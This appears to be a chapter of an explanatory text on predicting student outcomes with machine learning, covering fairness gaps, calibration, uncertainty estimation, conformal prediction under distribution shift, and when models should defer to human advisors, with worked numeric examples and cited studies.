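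The distance between two groups' predictions is how far, on average, the predictions in one group would have to move to match those in the other. For the predicted first-year grades of 20,798 American law students, the distance was 1.03 when the model used race and gender, 0.47 without them, and 0.13 when their effects were removed too. Deleting the attributes alone therefore left almost half of the distance. For students with and without a disability in one OULAD course, deleting the attribute reduced the distance from 0.072 to 0.034, and removing its effects made almost no further difference. An algorithm drew the map of influences for that course by assuming that they are all linear, so the map may be wrong.

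Similar average predictions for different groups aren't necessarily fairer. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* argues that if two groups really perform differently, a model that predicts the same average for both is wrong about at least one of them. Suppose one group answers 60% of questions correctly and the other 50%, and a model adjusted to close the gap predicts 55% for both. A tutoring program that offers help when the predicted chance of success is low will offer too little help to the second group, and may end that group's practice too early.

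The paper also gives the smallest possible cost of removing such a gap from a model that doesn't know which group a student belongs to. The mean squared error rises by at least

p₀p₁Δ²/R²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap in the best model's average predictions, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's information about students explains. With two equally large groups, a gap of 10 percentage points and an R² of 0.2, the cost is 0.25 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.0125. If R² is only 0.1, the cost doubles to 0.025. The model then has only weak clues to who belongs to which group, so it has to change its predictions more to remove the same gap.

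The paper tested this on a knowledge-tracing network trained on data from Eedi. Erasing the group signal from the network's hidden state left most of the gap, because the network also used the skill tested by the next question. Correcting the final predictions removed the gap but raised the Brier score by 0.021 on average, nearly as much as the difference between boosted trees and logistic regression in the OULAD comparison. The reduction carried over to new classes in four of five tests. The paper also cites an earlier audit of knowledge-tracing networks on Eedi data, in which a socioeconomic bias persisted despite reweighting and adversarial debiasing. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict a student's group from the first network's output or hidden state, and trains the first to make that prediction harder.

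In a simulated tutoring program, the program's goal and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the model had removed information about students' groups. Requiring a minimum level of knowledge in each group kept the program from narrowing the gap by letting one group learn less. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well.

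## How a network can state its uncertainty

The output of a network's final unit looks like a probability, but nothing in the formula ensures that 90% of the students with an output of 0.9 will fail. The actual share who fail can be quite different, even when the students haven't changed since training. A single number also can't show whether the training data contained thousands of similar students or none.

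### Why 0.9 may not mean 90%

Training can make a network overconfident. Even after a large network classifies almost every training student correctly, training can still lower its loss by making its predictions more extreme. If a student failed, raising the predicted risk of failure from 90% to 99% cuts the loss for that student from 0.11 to 0.01. The extreme predictions fit the training students because the network has partly memorized their outcomes. But among new students with a predicted risk of 99%, far more than 1% may pass.

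Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured calibration in networks that classify images and texts. They grouped predictions by confidence, the probability a network gives to its chosen answer, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, and 4.9 points for an old five-layer design on the same images. Networks for student records are usually closer in size to the smaller one, so they may be less overconfident. But Gervet and colleagues found poor calibration in some of the best knowledge tracing models, so developers still have reason to measure calibration.

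Temperature scaling is a simple correction. If z is the sum in the final unit, the corrected probability is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on students whose data was not used in training. Suppose that 75% of these students with a predicted risk of 90% fail, and 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. A risk of 90% corresponds to z = 2.2. Dividing z by T = 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to a risk of 75%, and the same T turns 10% into 25%. In the 110-layer network, adjusting this one number reduced the gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

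Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the students or move anyone across the 50% threshold, so accuracy at that threshold stays the same. The list of flagged students can still change if the college uses another threshold. With T = 2, a student's predicted risk of 20% becomes 33%, so a college that flags everyone above 30% would now flag that student.

Temperature scaling is the recalibration formula from the section on updating a model, with a = 0 and b = 1/T. It moves all predicted risks toward 50% or all of them away from 50%. If more students fail in a new cohort, so that a predicted 10% should be 20% and a predicted 90% should be 95%, no temperature can correct both. Guo and colleagues assume that the students used to choose T come from the same distribution as the new ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in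 which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

### Two students with the same prediction

Even a well-calibrated 50% chance of passing can describe very different situations. Suppose Ana has three semesters of grades and a full record of activity on the learning platform. The training data contain 400 students with almost the same record, of whom 200 passed. Data on another 4,000 such students would leave the estimate near 50%. The uncertainty about whether Ana will pass is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome.

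Ben is returning to college at 61 after a career abroad. He has no recent grades and prints out all his readings, so the platform records almost nothing about him. Nobody in the training data resembles him. The network gives him 50% too, but if training had started from different random weights, it might have given him 15% or 85%. The uncertainty about him is mostly epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and data on a few hundred similar students would reduce it.

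The division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the college records. If Ana's 400 counterparts work different numbers of hours for pay, and the college starts recording those hours, part of what looked like chance may become predictable.

### Repeated passes with units switched off

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the computer switches off a random selection of units, say 20%, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Normally all units are on when the network makes predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, the developer leaves dropout on and runs the same student's data through the network many times. Each pass uses different units and gives a somewhat different prediction.

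The mean of the passes is the prediction, and their variance, or its square root, the standard deviation, measures how much they disagree. Another measure is entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for a probability of 0% or 100%. Here are four passes for each student:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 48%, 50%, 52%, 50% | 10%, 90%, 30%, 70% |
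| Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 32 points |
| Entropy of the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy of the passes | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The entropy of the mean prediction is the total uncertainty, which is the same for both students. The average entropy of the individual passes estimates the aleatoric part, and subtracting that average from the total estimates the epistemic part.

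Mitton and colleagues, who used 100 passes per prediction on knowledge tracing networks, warn that this split doesn't always separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. They mostly rely on variance and total entropy instead. The variance also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. The rate was 50% for SAKT and 20% for DKT and AKT, so a network with a higher variance hadn't necessarily learned less. As students answered more questions, the variance shrank in SAKT and AKT, as expected. In DKT it grew over the first 20 questions and then levelled off.

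Hu and Rangwala (2019), in *Reliable Deep Grade Prediction with Uncertainty Estimation*, applied the method to course grades in five majors at a large American public university. A feed-forward network predicted a student's grade in next term's course from the grades in earlier courses. They calculated the variance of a prediction as

σ² = 1/τ + the variance of the passes,

where 1/τ is a constant that the developer tunes. The 95% range is the mean plus or minus 1.96σ. If the mean is 2.6 grade points, 1/τ is 0.12 and the variance of the passes is 0.04, σ is 0.4 and the range runs from 1.8 to 3.4.

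Hu and Rangwala tested on later terms than they trained on, which few studies of uncertainty in education have done. In all five majors, the ranges contained the true grade about as often as they should have, and errors were larger where the variance was larger. These results are encouraging, but the tuned constant can make ranges the right width on average even if the passes contribute little. The test terms, in 2016 and 2017, also came shortly after the training data, with no upheaval like the pandemic in between.

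### Ensembles and uncertain knowledge states

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five or ten, trained separately from different random starting weights. Their average output is the prediction, and their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. The mean, variance and entropy in the table also apply here, with networks in place of passes.

Training networks separately can reveal disagreements that dropout misses. For example, some networks in an ensemble might rely on the number of active days and others on the number of sessions, which are usually correlated. They would agree about most students but disagree about someone who visits the platform every day for a single short session. Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one, but this hardly matters for the small networks that colleges use. Mitton and colleagues say ensembles and temperature scaling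 still need to be tested as comparisons in knowledge tracing.

Cheng and colleagues built uncertainty into the network itself. Their model, UKT, represents each answer and each state of a student's knowledge as a normal distribution, with one vector for the mean and another for the spread. Where SAKT multiplies vectors to compare them, UKT uses the Wasserstein distance, whose square in one dimension is

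(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Two states with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 are 0.4 apart, and past answers at a smaller distance from the next question get more weight.

UKT also trains on altered histories so that lucky guesses and slips affect it less. If a student's last answer was right, the program copies the student's history and changes all the earlier right answers to wrong ones. The copy looks like a weak student who guessed correctly once. Training pushes the states of the real student and the copy apart, so that one right answer at the end doesn't make them look alike. If the last answer was wrong, the program changes the earlier wrong answers to right ones.

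UKT's AUC was 0.001 to 0.009 higher than that of the best competing model on five data sets and 0.0015 lower on the sixth. The gains are small, and they don't show that the spread is a good measure of uncertainty. The last layer combines the mean and spread into one probability, and Cheng and colleagues report only the AUC and accuracy of that probability. To show that the spread is useful to a teacher, they would have to check whether predictions with a large spread are wrong more often. Their main evidence that the spread captures epistemic uncertainty is a pair of heat maps, in which it varies smoothly in one data set and abruptly in another.

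### A range of exam marks

Dropout and ensembles give no guarantee about how often they will be right. Conformal prediction does, under one condition. According to Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their research group developed it in the 1990s. It works with any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs four steps to produce ranges of exam marks with 90% coverage:

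1. Train the network on some of the past students.
2. Predict the marks of 99 other past students, the calibration students, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 12 marks.
4. Predict a new student's mark and add and subtract 12.

A prediction of 58 becomes a range of 46 to 70. If the pass mark is 50, that range includes both failing and passing marks, so the college can't rule out either at this confidence level. A prediction of 66 becomes a range of 54 to 78, where every mark is a pass.

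The 90th smallest error gives 90% coverage if the 99 calibration students and the new student are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new student's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. With probability 90% it is among the 90 smallest, and then the range contains the true mark. In general, with n calibration students and a permitted miss rate of α, the method takes the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With only eight students and 90% coverage, that rank is nine but there are only eight errors, so the range would have to include every possible mark.

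The argument doesn't require a good network. A bad one also gets 90% coverage, but with ranges so wide that they may be useless.

For outcomes such as pass and fail, the method produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a range. The developer can define the error as 1 minus the network's predicted probability of the actual outcome. If the 90th smallest error is 0.65, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 35%. A student with a 20% predicted risk of failing gets the set "pass", and a student with a 45% risk gets "pass or fail".

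Researchers have tried the method on several kinds of student data. *Beyond the Score* (2025) uses it to give a set of possible scores for an essay, again with a 90% target. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to data on student burnout and depression, with simpler models than neural networks. It used only 89 students for calibration. They came from the same test set as the students used to check the ranges, so a successful check is little evidence that the ranges would be reliable for next year's students.

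### Ninety percent of whom?

The 90% is an average over students and over the calibration groups the developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration students, the true coverage of the ranges from one group is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

Average coverage can hide large differences between students. Suppose 80% of students are full-time and 20% part-time. If the 12-mark range contains the true mark for 95% of full-time and 70% of part-time students, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but the range misses the true mark for 30% of part-time students. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can promise 90% coverage for every individual under all possible distributions unless its ranges have infinite average length. A college can instead calibrate the range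 separately for each group, if each group is large enough.

Early warning systems have a similar problem with outcomes. If 15% of students fail, a model that gives everyone the set "pass" has 85% coverage but misses every student who fails. *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes class-conditional versions, which aim for the chosen coverage separately for each outcome. A college should ask for one of these versions because it wants to find the students who fail.

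### When the new cohort is different

Exchangeability fails when the new students differ systematically from the calibration students. Suppose that part-time students make up 60% of the new cohort instead of 20%, and that the errors within each group stay the same, so the ranges still contain the actual marks of 95% of full-time students and 70% of part-time students. Overall coverage would fall from 90% to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The output would not show this drop, because every range would still be 24 marks wide.

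A concept shift can do more damage. Suppose the instructor changes the exam and every student scores 10 marks lower than before. If the old errors followed a normal distribution centered on zero, the ranges would contain only about 61% of the true marks.

Tibshirani and colleagues developed weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift. It gives each calibration student the same weight as importance weighting would. In the example, full-time students get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and part-time students 0.6/0.2 = 3. The method then takes the smallest error below which at least 90% of the total weight lies. The total includes the new student's weight, which is assigned to an infinitely large error. Suppose a range of plus or minus 18 marks covers 98% of full-time and 85% of part-time students. Coverage for the new mix of students is then 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 85% ≈ 90%, and the prediction of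 58 becomes a range of 40 to 76. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the ranges would have shrunk if easier-to-predict students had become more common.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, after drawing a test sample that created an artificial covariate shift. The target was 90%:

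| | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shift, unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

They estimated the weights with a classifier, as in importance weighting, so a college could do this in the first weeks of term.

Weighting makes coverage vary more from one calibration group to another, because in the example with part-time students, the 99 weighted calibration students are worth only about 50 equally weighted ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case in which one group's weight is 21. Some theoretical guarantees scale with the largest weight, so they would be only as strong as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the guarantee also requires the new cases to fall within the range of the old ones. Even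 within that range, a student like Ben, who is very rare in the old data, may have a weight so large that his predicted range includes every possible mark. With 99 calibration students, this happens once his weight exceeds about 11.

Like importance weighting, the method can't correct a concept shift, such as the harder exam. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a corresponding method for label shift, with weights based on how much more or less common each outcome has become. To use it, the college needs an estimate of the new failure rate.

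### A limit on the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage can fall when nobody knows exactly what has changed. The developer gives each calibration student i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example a lower weight for older cohorts. If the students are independent of each other, then

loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σwᵢtᵢ / (1 + Σwᵢ).

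Here tᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of student i's error and that of the new student's error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If student i's error has a 10% chance of being above 12 marks and the new student's has a 20% chance, tᵢ is at least 0.1.

Suppose there are 100 calibration students from each of the last three years, and t is 0.02 for last year, 0.05 for the year before and 0.10 for the oldest cohort. With equal weights, coverage can fall by at most about 11 points, from 90% to 79%. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, from newest to oldest, it can fall by at most 8 points, and with last year's students alone, by at most 4. But using only last year's students leaves 100 calibration students instead of 300, so the width of the ranges depends more on chance. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 are a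 compromise, equivalent to about 233 equally weighted students.

The formula uses errors rather than features, so a change in a feature that the network ignores does not lower the guaranteed coverage. The limit also applies to a concept shift, but it may be too loose to be useful. For the exam on which everyone lost 10 marks, it guarantees coverage of only about 22%, while the actual coverage was 61%. The college also can't calculate t for the new cohort until it has the marks.

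Barber and colleagues therefore see the result mainly as a reason to favor recent data. The developer needs only a rough idea of which past students most resemble the new ones, but has to fix the weights without looking at the calibration data. The 90% guarantee still holds if nothing has changed, whereas the method of Tibshirani and colleagues has no guarantee if the estimated weights are wrong. On Australian electricity data, which drifted over time, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the version that favored recent data stayed close to 90%. An abrupt change is harder to handle, because last year's students may be no more like the new ones than those of five years ago.

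Barber and colleagues also describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that widens the ranges when recent coverage has been too low and narrows them when it has been too high. Like the error detectors described earlier, it suits a tutoring program better than a course with a single exam at the end.

The methods differ in what the college has to know about the new cohort:

| Method | What the college must know | When it can fail |
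|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Outcomes of students like the new ones | Any shift that changes how often students with a given score fail |
| Dropout and ensembles | Each new student's features | Concept shift, and some covariate shifts |
| Split conformal prediction | That old and new students are exchangeable | Any shift that changes the errors |
| Conformal prediction weighted by features | The features of many new students | Concept shift, or kinds of students missing from the old data |
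| Conformal prediction with fixed weights | Roughly which past cohorts are most similar | Abrupt change |

### Why the spread may not rise

The variance of a network's predictions doesn't always rise when the students or the course change. After a pure concept shift it can't, because the network calculates every pass from the student's features and its own weights, and neither has changed. In the earlier example of concept shift, the risk for students who missed the first assignment fell from 60% to 30%. If every pass predicted about 60% for these students before the shift, every pass still does. The same is true of an ensemble, because all its networks learned from the same old outcomes.

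Under covariate shift, the variance may rise for unfamiliar students, but not necessarily. For students who handed in the first assignment and were at least as active as average, the toy network has a final sum of −0.6 − a, where a is the number of clicks relative to the average, in standard deviations. An average student has a risk of 35%. If a new platform records 1,600 clicks for the work that used to produce the average of 400, and the standard deviation is 200, a becomes 6 and the risk falls to 0.1%. Two other networks in an ensemble might have learned to multiply a by −0.8 and −1.2 instead of −1, which would give risks of 0.5% and 0.04%. All three networks give the student a very low risk, although nobody in the training data had anywhere near this many clicks. Comparing the new click counts with the old ones would have revealed the problem.

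A developer could make an ensemble somewhat more sensitive to concept shift by training each network on a different past cohort. If the link between homework and exam marks has weakened every year, the networks' predictions should differ for students with excellent homework. The ensemble still couldn't detect a change that first occurred this year.

Most of the evidence on student data doesn't address this question. Mitton and colleagues tested dropout on students the networks hadn't seen, but not on a later cohort. Cheng and colleagues also held out students rather than years. Hu and Rangwala used later terms, but didn't report whether the variance rose when grades became harder to predict.

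Conformal ranges can at least help the college detect a concept shift once the marks are known. If it gave each of 300 students a 90% range, about 30 marks should fall outside their ranges without a shift. With 99 calibration students, that number could reach 45 by chance but would rarely reach 60. After the harder exam, it would be about 118.

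## When the model should withhold a prediction

A college can use selective prediction, in which the model gives a prediction only when its confidence is high enough and a person decides the remaining cases. The answer rate is the share of cases in which the model gives a prediction. Many papers call this "coverage", but that term has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) argue in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* that if a warning system predicts that a student will pass but the prediction is very uncertain, the teacher should look at that student more closely. How uncertain the prediction must be depends on how much harm mistakes do and how much work reviews take.

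### Which risks to leave to a person

Suppose a false alarm costs a college 1 unit, a missed student costs 5, and a review costs 0.5. In a review, an advisor reads the student's file, perhaps calls the student, and then decides. Assume for now that the advisor always decides correctly. If a student's calibrated risk of failing is p, the expected costs are:

- 1 − p for a flag, because the flag is a false alarm if the student passes
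- 5p for no flag, because the college misses the student if the student fails
- 0.5 for a review

A review has a lower expected loss than a flag if the student's risk is below 50%, and a lower expected loss than doing nothing if the risk is above 10%. The model should therefore flag students with a risk above 50%, take no action for those below 10%, and withhold a prediction for everyone in between so that they are reviewed. For a student with a 30% risk, the expected loss is 0.7 for a flag, 1.5 for doing nothing and 0.5 for a review.

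In general, if a false alarm costs F, a missed student M and a review R, the model should stay silent for risks between R/M and 1 − R/F. The dearer the review, the narrower this band:

| Cost of a review | Risks to leave to a person |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% to 75% |
| 0.5 | 10% to 50% |
| 0.7 | 14% to 30% |
| 0.8 | 16% to 20% |
| 0.84 or more | none |

The two limits meet at a risk of 1/6, or 17%. A college that can't afford any reviews should flag everyone above this threshold.

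If staff can review only 100 students, they should choose those for whom a review most reduces the expected loss. For a student with risk p, the expected loss is 5p if the college leaves the student alone, 1 − p if it flags the student and 0.5 if it reviews the student. A review therefore reduces the loss by the smaller of 5p and 1 − p, minus 0.5. The reduction is 0.2 at a 30% risk, 0.1 at 12% and 0.05 at 45%, and it is greatest at 17%. If exactly 100 students have risks between 14% and 30%, the college should review them, flag everyone above 30% and leave the others alone, as it would if the loss from each review were 0.7.

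The idea of setting a penalty for withholding a prediction is old, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and withheld predictions to a 1970 paper by Chow. Studies of student data often withhold predictions in a range of probabilities centered on 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm and a missed student are equally harmful. Gautam and Katuwal Chhetri, in *When Should Educational AI Stay Silent?*, trained logistic regression on OULAD and withheld every prediction between 20% and 80%. This left 53% of students with a prediction, and 7.3% of those predictions were wrong, compared with 20% when the model made a prediction for every student.

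When the model withheld predictions for roughly 3,080 students, false alarms fell from 577 to 75 and missed students from 720 to 177. Someone would still have to judge those 3,080 students, and could make errors too. With penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed student and 0.5 for a review, the total penalty falls from about 4,180 to 2,500 if the reviewers are always right. If they make the same mistakes the model would have made, it rises to about 5,720. The paper also splits the students at random and gives no cutoff date for its features, so a model used early in a course would probably have to withhold more predictions to be as accurate.

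The cost rule treats Ana and Ben from the previous section alike, since both have a predicted risk of 50%. But Ben's prediction is less trustworthy because the training data contain nobody like him. A review would probably also help him more, since an advisor could learn that he prints out his readings, which is important information missing from the model. So there is a case for withholding predictions when the training data contain too little information about similar students, even if the predicted risk isn't in the middle range.

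### Deferring a fifth of the answers on Eedi

Mitton and colleagues tested three knowledge tracing networks, DKT, SAKT and AKT, and withheld the 20% of predictions with the highest variance across the dropout passes. The test data were 100 math answers from each of 1,493 students on Eedi who weren't in the training data.

The networks were right on 72.2% to 72.4% of all predictions. On the predictions that were not deferred, accuracy was higher by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, AUC by 0.019 to 0.024 and the F1 score by 1.4 to 4.3 points. Errors were 1.45 to 1.60 times as frequent among the deferred predictions as among the rest.

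These gains are modest. The figures imply that 37% to 40% of the deferred predictions were wrong, compared with about 25% of those the networks kept. Most of the deferred predictions were therefore right, and the kept predictions still included more than 70% of all errors.

The networks' deferrals depended on more than question difficulty. When Mitton and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by difficulty, the deferred predictions were wrong more often than the rest in every group, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as often in the hardest one. Deferring the cases that were ambiguous under a simple item response model raised AUC by less than 0.005. Question difficulty, student ability and similar measures explained at most 23% of the variation in the networks' epistemic uncertainty.

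Some of the unexplained variation may be noise from the random passes or from training each network only once, so the paper goes too far in concluding that a platform needs the network's own uncertainty estimates.

In a class of 30 students who each answer 100 questions, the network would defer about 600 predictions, more than any teacher could review. Mitton and colleagues suggest that the program could instead give students an easier diagnostic question or a short quiz. This is better than leaving the cases for the teacher, since one more question takes very little time.

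The evidence comes from one data set and only from students with at least 100 recorded answers. The study did not include a test on a later cohort. It also did not include a classroom trial, so nobody knows whether students would learn more.

Mitton and colleagues also compared deferral rates across groups of students. The rates were similar for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender (19–22%), but rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. This is probably because older students get harder questions. Among four groups of students ranked by ability, the weakest group had the lowest rate (16–17%).

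The paper treats this as fair because the networks don't hand weak students over to teachers by default. But it also means that the networks' predictions are most confident for the weakest students. The paper notes that the networks can predict failure very confidently on hard questions, and warns that such predictions about particular students could do harm. For example, a program that relies on a confident prediction of failure might keep giving a student easy exercises, leaving the student few chances to prove the prediction wrong. The paper doesn't compare the accuracy of the remaining predictions across the four ability groups, which would be necessary to find out whether the low rate is good for weak students.

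### Withholding predictions or flagging a fixed share

For dropout, the most useful comparison is by Wu, Duan and Luo (2026), in *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*. They used boosted trees, not a neural network, to predict from the first four weeks of OULAD courses who would withdraw. The test set had 4,359 registrations from course runs that weren't in the training data, and 26% of these ended in withdrawal. Wu and colleagues either withheld the predictions closest to 50% or flagged a fixed share of students with the highest risks:

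| | Flags | Flags that are right | Withdrawals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate 100% | 748 | 72% | 47% |
| Answer rate 80% | 506 | 81% | 36% |
| Answer rate 50% | 301 | 89% | 24% |
| Riskiest 10% flagged | 435 | 83% | 32% |
| Riskiest 20% flagged | 871 | 67% | 51% |
| Riskiest 30% flagged | 1,307 | 55% | 63% |

Withholding the predictions closest to 50% removes the flags with the lowest predicted risks, so the remaining flags go to the same students as they would if the college flagged a fixed share of the same size. If nobody reviews the students left without a prediction, withholding only raises the college's threshold for flagging. At an answer rate of 80%, there are 872 of these students, and the published figures imply that about 37% of them withdrew.

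If advisors reviewed all 872 and were always right, the college would catch 65% of withdrawals. But staff would have to handle 1,378 students, and simply contacting the 1,307 highest-risk students would catch 63%. Reviews are worthwhile only if they are clearly less work than contacting the student directly.

The costs used above similarly suggest that a college should check that its threshold suits its costs before it sets up a review process. Flagging everyone above 50% costs about 3,220 units. Withholding a fifth of the predictions and reviewing them without error reduces this to about 2,550, but lowering the threshold to 30% with no review reduces it to about 2,620. Withholding predictions from 10% to 50% might do better than withholding a band centered on 50%.

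The accuracy of the flags also varied with which course runs were used for testing. In the main test, 83.4% of flags on the riskiest tenth of students were right. In five other tests, with different randomly chosen runs held out, the average was 89.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Each test combined several runs, so accuracy in single courses probably varied more.

Real accuracy may be lower than all these figures, because the data apparently include every OULAD registration, even those of students who had withdrawn by the end of week four.

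A fixed share keeps the workload predictable, but it can make differences between groups worse. *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* rebuilt the model behind a warning system in use and found that sorting students into risk tiers by percentile amplified the disparities in the model's predictions.

### Gaps between groups

Withholding low-confidence predictions can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for one group. Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 older students. It makes 60 of them with high confidence, but only 20 of those are right and 40 are wrong, because it treats rare logins as a sign of giving up. It makes the other 40 with low confidence, and 25 of those are right. If the model predicts for everyone, 45 of its 100 predictions are right. If it withholds the 40 low-confidence predictions, only 20 of the remaining 60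 are right, or 33%.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups, using networks that classify photos, X-rays and texts. As the networks withheld more predictions, average accuracy rose on all five data sets. On a hair-color data set, accuracy fell for the group with the least accurate predictions. On three others, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, when the network answered half as often, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points. Using dropout to measure confidence gave similar results.

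Jones and colleagues chose data sets, none of them about students, on which networks were known to rely on misleading clues. Student records contain such clues too, as the example with logins shows. As a remedy, they trained the network to be about equally accurate in every group when it withholds nothing. Withholding then improved accuracy in all groups. Training this way requires knowing each student's group, and a college that buys its model usually can't retrain it. The college can still count, for each group, how many predictions the model withholds and how many of the rest are wrong. Neither Mitton and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report these errors by group.

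### Whether staff judge better than the model

The cost rule was based on reviewers who make no mistakes. If advisors instead miss 20% of the students who will fail and wrongly flag 10% of those who will pass, a review costs 0.5 + 0.2 × 5p + 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.6 + 0.9p. The range of risks worth reviewing then shrinks from 10–50% to 15–21%.

Akmanchi, Bird and Castleman found in *Human versus Machine* that college advisors slightly outperformed a prediction algorithm, mainly for students they had interacted with more often. For students they had seen less, the algorithm was about as accurate, even though the advisors had much more information. In Danish university admissions, *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2025) found that neural-style sequence models predicted who would complete a degree more accurately than human judgment or school grades did.

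These averages don't settle the question, because a reviewer has to be better than the model only on the cases where the model withholds a prediction. But they suggest that an advisor who has never met a student should look for information beyond the record the model used, for example by talking to the student or the instructor.

Staff may also follow the score instead of their own judgment. In experiments by Kaufmann (2019), teachers selected the student an advisor recommended more often than expected by chance, especially when the advice came from human counselors. Withholding the score prevents this, but the absence of a score can also influence staff.

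The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing trouble, which can have up to three causes, each with its own treatment. Some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. For others, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows the decisions on which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld:

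| | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still left out more needed ones than they did without a model. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. The increase in omitted treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference properly.

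An advisor could make the same mistake with a student left unflagged because the prediction was too uncertain. A college should therefore list these students separately, with an instruction to check them, instead of leaving their flags blank. The study used online cases and no students, so it is unknown whether this would work.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

A college could also show every score with its uncertainty and let staff decide. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, tested this with online workers forecasting college admissions. Showing uncertainty in ordered categories was more likely to help them judge when to adopt the model's prediction. But the workers weren't advisors and had no responsibility for the applicants.

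*Should We Communicate the Uncertainty of Educational Effects to Teachers?*, by Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis, reports two experiments with teachers, although the estimates they saw were about teaching methods, not students at risk. In the first experiment, 495 teachers in England read that a method gave pupils, for example, two extra months of progress. Some also read that the gain could be between one and three months, and others that it could be between zero and four.

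The teachers found the descriptions with a range as easy to understand as those without one. But those who saw the wide range trusted the information less than those who saw no range, and thought the method less effective. In the second experiment, with 500 teachers, a range also lowered trust in the people who wrote the description. The effects were small, at 0.18 to 0.37 standard deviations.

The teachers rated the narrow and the wide range as almost equally uncertain (4.06 and 4.08, compared with 3.76 without a range). They seem to have noticed that the figure was uncertain, but not by how much. If advisors react to risk scores in the same way, they might discount a risk of "25% to 35%" about as much as one of "5% to 80%". The cost rule already produces a plain instruction, such as "check this student", which would avoid the problem.

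### Confident mistakes about a new cohort

Selective prediction helps only with mistakes the model makes with low confidence. *Characterizing Algorithmic Performance in Machine Learning for Education*, a thesis, describes models of student success that make wrong predictions with very high confidence. A change in the students or the course can produce many of these high-confidence mistakes at once.

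Suppose the failure rate rises from 20% to 35% through label shift, as in the earlier example. A student whose risk the old model puts at 8% now has a true risk of 16%. The college should review this student but won't, because the model's score is below 10%. After a concept shift, the dropout passes may agree as closely as before, and deferring the highest-variance predictions won't help either.

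The college can correct the scores if it knows the new failure rate. It can also have advisors review a random sample of the students with confident predictions. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 5% for 600 students, and advisors check 50 of them. The chance that they find six or more who are heading for failure is under 4% if the prediction is right, but 83% if the true average is 16%. This assumes that advisors can recognize such students early; otherwise the college has to wait for the grades. At 0.5 units each, the 50 reviews add up to 25 units, as much as missing five students.

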